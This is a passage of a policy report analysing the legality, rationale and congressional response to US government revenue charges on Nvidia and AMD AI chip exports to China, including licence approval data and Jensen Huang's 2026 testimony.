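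Low sales make any injury from the 25% charge harder to prove. Commerce Secretary Lutnick testified in April 2026 that no H200s had gone to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026). Senator Chris Coons then asked him how many of the chips the department had licensed and how many had shipped.

The company most likely to sue may be one that has not yet had to pay. Peter Harrell, a National Security Council official under President Biden, told Export Compliance Daily that he did not expect Nvidia or AMD to sue but thought other exporters eventually would if such fees became routine.

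### Lawsuits and inquiries up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, no publicly known lawsuit appears to have asked a court to strike down either charge. The closest is a case that two Nvidia shareholders filed in Delaware on 14 January, the day of Trump's proclamation. *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China* (Montgomery, 2026) reports that they alleged unlawful agreements and possible conflicts of interest. They argued that ECRA prohibits the payments but asked only for company records, which could show what Nvidia agreed to. No ruling in the case appears to have been reported.

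In a separate criminal case in Houston about the smuggling of Nvidia chips, Judge Kenneth Hoyt required prosecutors to produce internal government documents on Trump's chip deals. He withdrew that requirement in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the two tax-writing committees, opened an investigation on 12 November. In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), they told Lutnick that the 25% charge appeared to be an unconstitutional export tax. They asked him to preserve, but not yet hand over, records on the Section 232 investigation, Nvidia's licence applications and the department's contacts with the company.

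## Whether permission to export should have a price

Even if the courts upheld both charges, the government would have to explain why it sells exemptions from a control it imposed for national security. Officials have given their reasons mostly in interviews and short remarks to the press.

### The administration's case

Officials argued that the H20 was too old to threaten American security. *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025) reports that Trump called it obsolete and Lutnick dismissed it as Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. Gordon also wrote that Huawei's chips lag behind Nvidia's most advanced products but compare favourably with those Nvidia sells in China. A ban on the H20 denies China less if a local chip can do much of the same work, although Huawei could not yet make enough chips.

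The administration also wanted Chinese developers to stay on American technology. Developers write AI programs to run on a particular chipmaker's software, and may have to rewrite and retest them to switch to another company's chips. If they stay with Nvidia, Huawei has fewer customers and less money to spend on better chips. Bessent said he did not want "the standard to become Chinese" or Huawei to have a "digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. On this view a complete ban is riskier, because it leaves the whole Chinese market to Huawei. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes a similar argument, that controls push China to develop its own chips, but adds that Beijing already has policies to do so.

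Trump argued that because Nvidia profits from a permission only the government can give, the public should get a share. Governments charge for other valuable permissions, such as the right to drill for oil on public land, but Nvidia's chips don't belong to the public.

The charge also works against the aim of keeping Chinese developers on American chips. A government that cared mainly about this aim would want the chips to be cheap, but if a chip would otherwise sell for $10,000, Nvidia has to charge about $11,765 to keep the same amount after paying 15%. The Tax Policy Center argued in August 2025 that the charge would make American chips less competitive in China and encourage Chinese companies to produce their own.

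### The critics' dilemma

Critics reply that if the H20 chip would help the Chinese military, a payment to the US government does not reduce that help. If the chip would not help, they argue, the government has no security reason to withhold a licence and so no basis for charging for one.

Risk comes in degrees, so some sales could be worth allowing with a payment but not without one. If a chip sells for $10,000, the 15% charge brings in $1,500. If officials put the expected harm to national security at $1,000, the country comes out ahead even before counting Nvidia's profit. If they put it at $5,000, the charge covers less than a third of the harm.

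But this defence works only if the charge is related to the harm, and the 15% charge depends only on revenue. Nvidia would owe the same amount on a chip for an online shop as on one for a military supplier. If it cut its prices, it would owe less per chip, although the chips would be just as powerful.

The rates do not seem to come from an estimate of risk either. In August 2025 Trump asked for 20% and settled for 15%. Huang described similar bargaining over the H200 when House lawmakers questioned him on 1 December 2026. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Trump started at 50%, Huang suggested 15%, and Trump decided on 25%, which Huang accepted. Officials may have assessed the risk separately.

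A security loss is also hard to make up for with cash. The trade talks offer a better defence of the H20 decision than the payment does. China produces about 90% of the world's rare earths, Gordon reported, and its limits on magnets made from them threatened American carmakers and defence companies. If releasing the H20 helped to restore those supplies, the United States traded some security in one area for some in another. The roughly $81 million that the 15% charge would have raised on the known sales would buy very little security by comparison.

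Conditions on a licence can make a sale safer. The January 2026 rule for the H200 requires independent testing in the United States and requires Chinese buyers to have compliance procedures that include customer screening, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Whether or not these conditions are strict enough, the government could impose them without asking for money.

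People still disagree about how dangerous the chips are. In July 2025, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, answered the claim that the H20 was too weak to matter by saying that his committee's bipartisan investigation had found that the chip "played a significant role" in the rise of companies like DeepSeek, Wccftech reported. The argument that a chip is too old to be dangerous is much weaker for the H200. In a letter to Lutnick, Moolenaar (2025) described that chip as "generations beyond" what China could make itself. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued in *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) that even a small number of H200s would benefit China's AI industry and military.

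### Incentives, allies and private bargains

A government that takes a share of sales earns money only if it grants the licence, so officials have a reason to approve sales they would otherwise reject. The Tax Policy Center called the arrangement an unusual business partnership, in which the government shares the revenue but bears none of the companies' losses. The government could also favour its partners over their competitors.

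The strength of this incentive depends on how much money is involved and who benefits from it. Some expected the charge to raise two billion dollars a year, which is small for the federal government. At that rate, it would take about 2,000 years to fill the budget gap created by Trump's 2025 tax and spending law, which the Tax Policy Center put at $4.1 trillion. BIS staff who review applications have no known personal stake in the receipts. Trump, who negotiated both rates himself, has more to gain politically because he has promised to make other countries and companies pay.

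Charging for export permission also gives the government an incentive to impose controls. The April 2025 halt on H20 sales allowed it to charge Nvidia in August for permission to resume them. There is no evidence that officials stopped the sales for that purpose, but a future administration could restrict a product and then sell the exemption.

Jennifer Lind, an international relations scholar at Dartmouth College, worried more about how officials would make decisions. She told Gordon that the deal suggested export controls depended on "political whim and personalist politics" instead of careful judgements about Chinese military power, and she called this "ruinous for a functioning export control regime". Exporters and foreign governments need to predict what Washington will allow, which is harder when it depends on a private meeting between Trump and a chief executive than when it depends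 on a technical threshold.

Private bargaining also favours companies with political access. The Tax Policy Center warned that a firm could use its influence to win an exemption that its competitors could not get. There is no sign of this between Nvidia and AMD, which both received the 15% rate, but a smaller exporter whose chief executive cannot get a meeting with the president might do worse.

The Tax Policy Center expected more smuggling too, since a charge on legal sales makes illegal ones relatively cheaper. The effect is probably minor for the H20. Smugglers have more to gain from chips that no company may legally sell to China, such as Nvidia's Blackwell models.

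American controls also rely on other countries. The Netherlands and Japan, for example, restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, partly at Washington's request, and their companies lose business as a result. Both governments may be less willing to keep those restrictions if Washington lets its own companies sell in return for a payment. Some former US officials pointed out that the United States used to reject Chinese attempts to bargain over security controls, according to the Congressional Research Service. China now has more reason to think an offer might work. These are reasonable worries, but it is hard to separate the effect of the payments from that of Trump's wider trade policy, which has given allies many other reasons to complain.

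### A model for other industries

On Bloomberg TV on 13 August 2025, Bessent said of the 15% charge, "Now that we have the model and the beta test, why not expand it?"

Analysts who spoke to Gordon that week expected a one-off. Ray Wang of the Futurum Group, a research firm, saw the 15% as an addition to a decision the administration had already made in the trade talks. Chris Miller, the author of *Chip War*, a history of the chip industry, thought a backlash in Congress, the media and the bureaucracy would probably discourage further weakening of controls. Less than four months later, Trump announced the sale of a much stronger chip at a higher rate.

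That expansion stayed within the AI chip industry, and no similar payment for export licences in another industry appears to have become public by early December 2026. The model could still spread, because the government also licenses exports of many other products. In May 2025 it restricted exports of chip design software and aircraft parts to China, then eased those controls during the trade talks. It could have asked the sellers for a share of revenue instead.

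Nvidia seems willing to pay again. Huang told the House lawmakers that the company would "of course comply" if the government wanted the same 25% from a hypothetical sale of Blackwell chips to China. He called access to the Chinese market "a big gift" and estimated the business Nvidia had left behind there at about $100 billion a year. With that much at stake, the company has little reason to resist a charge, whatever it thinks of the policy.

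Trump has also considered having the government take a stake in Nvidia, Cameron reported. As a shareholder, the government would lose money if the company did badly, which would answer the Tax Policy Center's complaint about sharing only the gains. But it would also profit from Nvidia's sales everywhere, and from any decision that hurt Nvidia's competitors.

### The reaction in Congress

The leaders of the House committee on China objected in August 2025, soon after the deal became public. Moolenaar warned against a precedent that "incentivizes the government to grant licenses" for technology that would improve China's AI. Krishnamoorthi said the deal would signal to China and American allies that US security principles were "negotiable for the right fee". He also told the Associated Press that export controls "aren't bargaining chips".

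Republicans in Congress gave the policy little open support, but many avoided criticising Trump. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) quoted a remark that there seemed to be no support in the House for the administration's policy on chip exports. Yet Jefferson Shreve, a Republican who was about to introduce a bill to give BIS 25 more technical experts, had not spoken out against Trump's decision. Moolenaar was similarly cautious in his December 2025 letter to Lutnick, declaring himself "fully committed" to Trump's vision for American AI dominance before raising "serious concerns" that the H200 sales would undermine it. He asked for a briefing on the evidence behind the decision by 15 January 2026, the day BIS issued its new licensing rule.

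Democrats were blunter. Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees, demanded records on the planned chip sales, Meeks's office announced. They invoked ECRA, which requires the Commerce Department to give licensing records to the chairman or senior minority member of the relevant committees on request.

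### Bills to restrict the sales

In early December 2025, senators introduced the SAFE Chips Act to limit shipments of advanced AI chips to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, followed on 19 December with the AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875). He modelled it on the rules for arms sales, under which the government notifies Congress of a major sale and lawmakers can try to block it. His draft covered any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025).

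The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026, with one member voting present, Roll Call (2026) reported. Fifteen other Republicans had joined Mast as co-sponsors, according to ArcaMax, despite opposition from White House adviser David Sacks. Sacks endorsed a social media post arguing that the bill would weaken Trump's ability to position the United States against China.

Reports differ on how the bill treats the H20. Bloomberg Government wrote that the draft made such chips subject to oversight, whereas Tom's Hardware reported in January that it would let companies sell the H20 and MI308 without a licence to buyers not on a US blacklist. The committee may have changed the text between the two reports. If the H20 and MI308 no longer needed licences, the government would have nothing to offer in return for the 15% payment.

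Neither bill, as sponsors and reporters described it, would directly ban the payments, set a rate or decide where the money goes. Under AI OVERWATCH, a president could apparently still ask for 25% on any sale that Congress did not block. Lawmakers who wanted to stop the payments could amend ECRA's ban on licence fees to clearly cover charges for using a licence as well as applying for one.

The main proposals had not become law by 4 December 2026. That day, Moolenaar and Mast said that Congress "must act to pass export control legislation before the end of the year" (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026). With so little time left, adding the proposals to the annual defence bill was probably the most realistic way to pass them. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January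 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### What the licence approvals show

On 19 November 2026 Mast published normally confidential licensing records. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals covered exports from December 2025 to May 2026. They included nearly 580,000 Nvidia H200s, Cameron reported, as well as AMD's MI325. These chips fall under the 25% charge, so the figures are only indirect evidence about the 15% arrangement.

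Four of the approved buyers are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes work with the Chinese military. The table uses the exact total from Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
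| All other buyers | about 608,000 | 69.1% |
| Total | 879,868 | 100% |

The four companies account for about 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called their share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had carried out a serious security review, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). He described the chips as "shipped", but the records show approvals, not shipments. The Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licences, Inquisitr reported.

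Far fewer chips seem to have reached China. The records listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped" on 11 May. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "very few". Reuters later reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the chip to China, but in November it reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from the H200 and related chips in China. If the 25% duty applied to all of those chips and their customs value matched their sale price, the government would have collected about $600 million, more than seven times the estimated total from the 15% charge.

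The overall approval rate is about 26%. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, took this as a sign that BIS was not approving everything "willy nilly". Meeks thought the agency had applied "little scrutiny". The rate alone cannot show who is right, because companies may ask for more chips than they expect to get. It would be more useful to know why BIS rejected the other requests and whether it overruled objections from other departments.

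The figures also cannot show that the money changed any decision. BIS relaxed its licensing policy just as the 25% duty began, so approvals would have risen even if officials had ignored the revenue. Separating the effect of the revenue from that of the policy change would require similar applications that involved no payment, or internal records of how officials weighed the money. In the H20 case, the July 2025 assurance to Nvidia supports Wang's view that the charge was added to a decision already made, though the payment may have affected when the licences came.

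The administration also tightened some controls in 2026. In June it blocked sales of controlled chips to Chinese companies outside mainland China, a decision Moolenaar praised in a statement from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026). In November BIS restricted Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries. These measures count against the idea that Washington was simply abandoning controls. They are weaker evidence that revenue played no part, because chips sent straight from Taiwan to data centres in other countries would not have owed the 25% duty anyway.

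### Questions for Huang and Lutnick

House lawmakers questioned Huang under oath on 1 December and pressed him repeatedly on the payments. He confirmed that Trump had personally negotiated the 25% rate, but his answers did not establish that Nvidia's permission to sell the H200 had depended on the money. Meeks nevertheless said that the testimony showed how far the administration had "put U.S. national security up for sale", and called for documents and testimony from senior officials.

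Two days later Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee, whose Republican chairman, Tim Scott, focused his opening statement on smuggling and remote access. Scott also said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Taken literally, that would end the licensed sales too. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.
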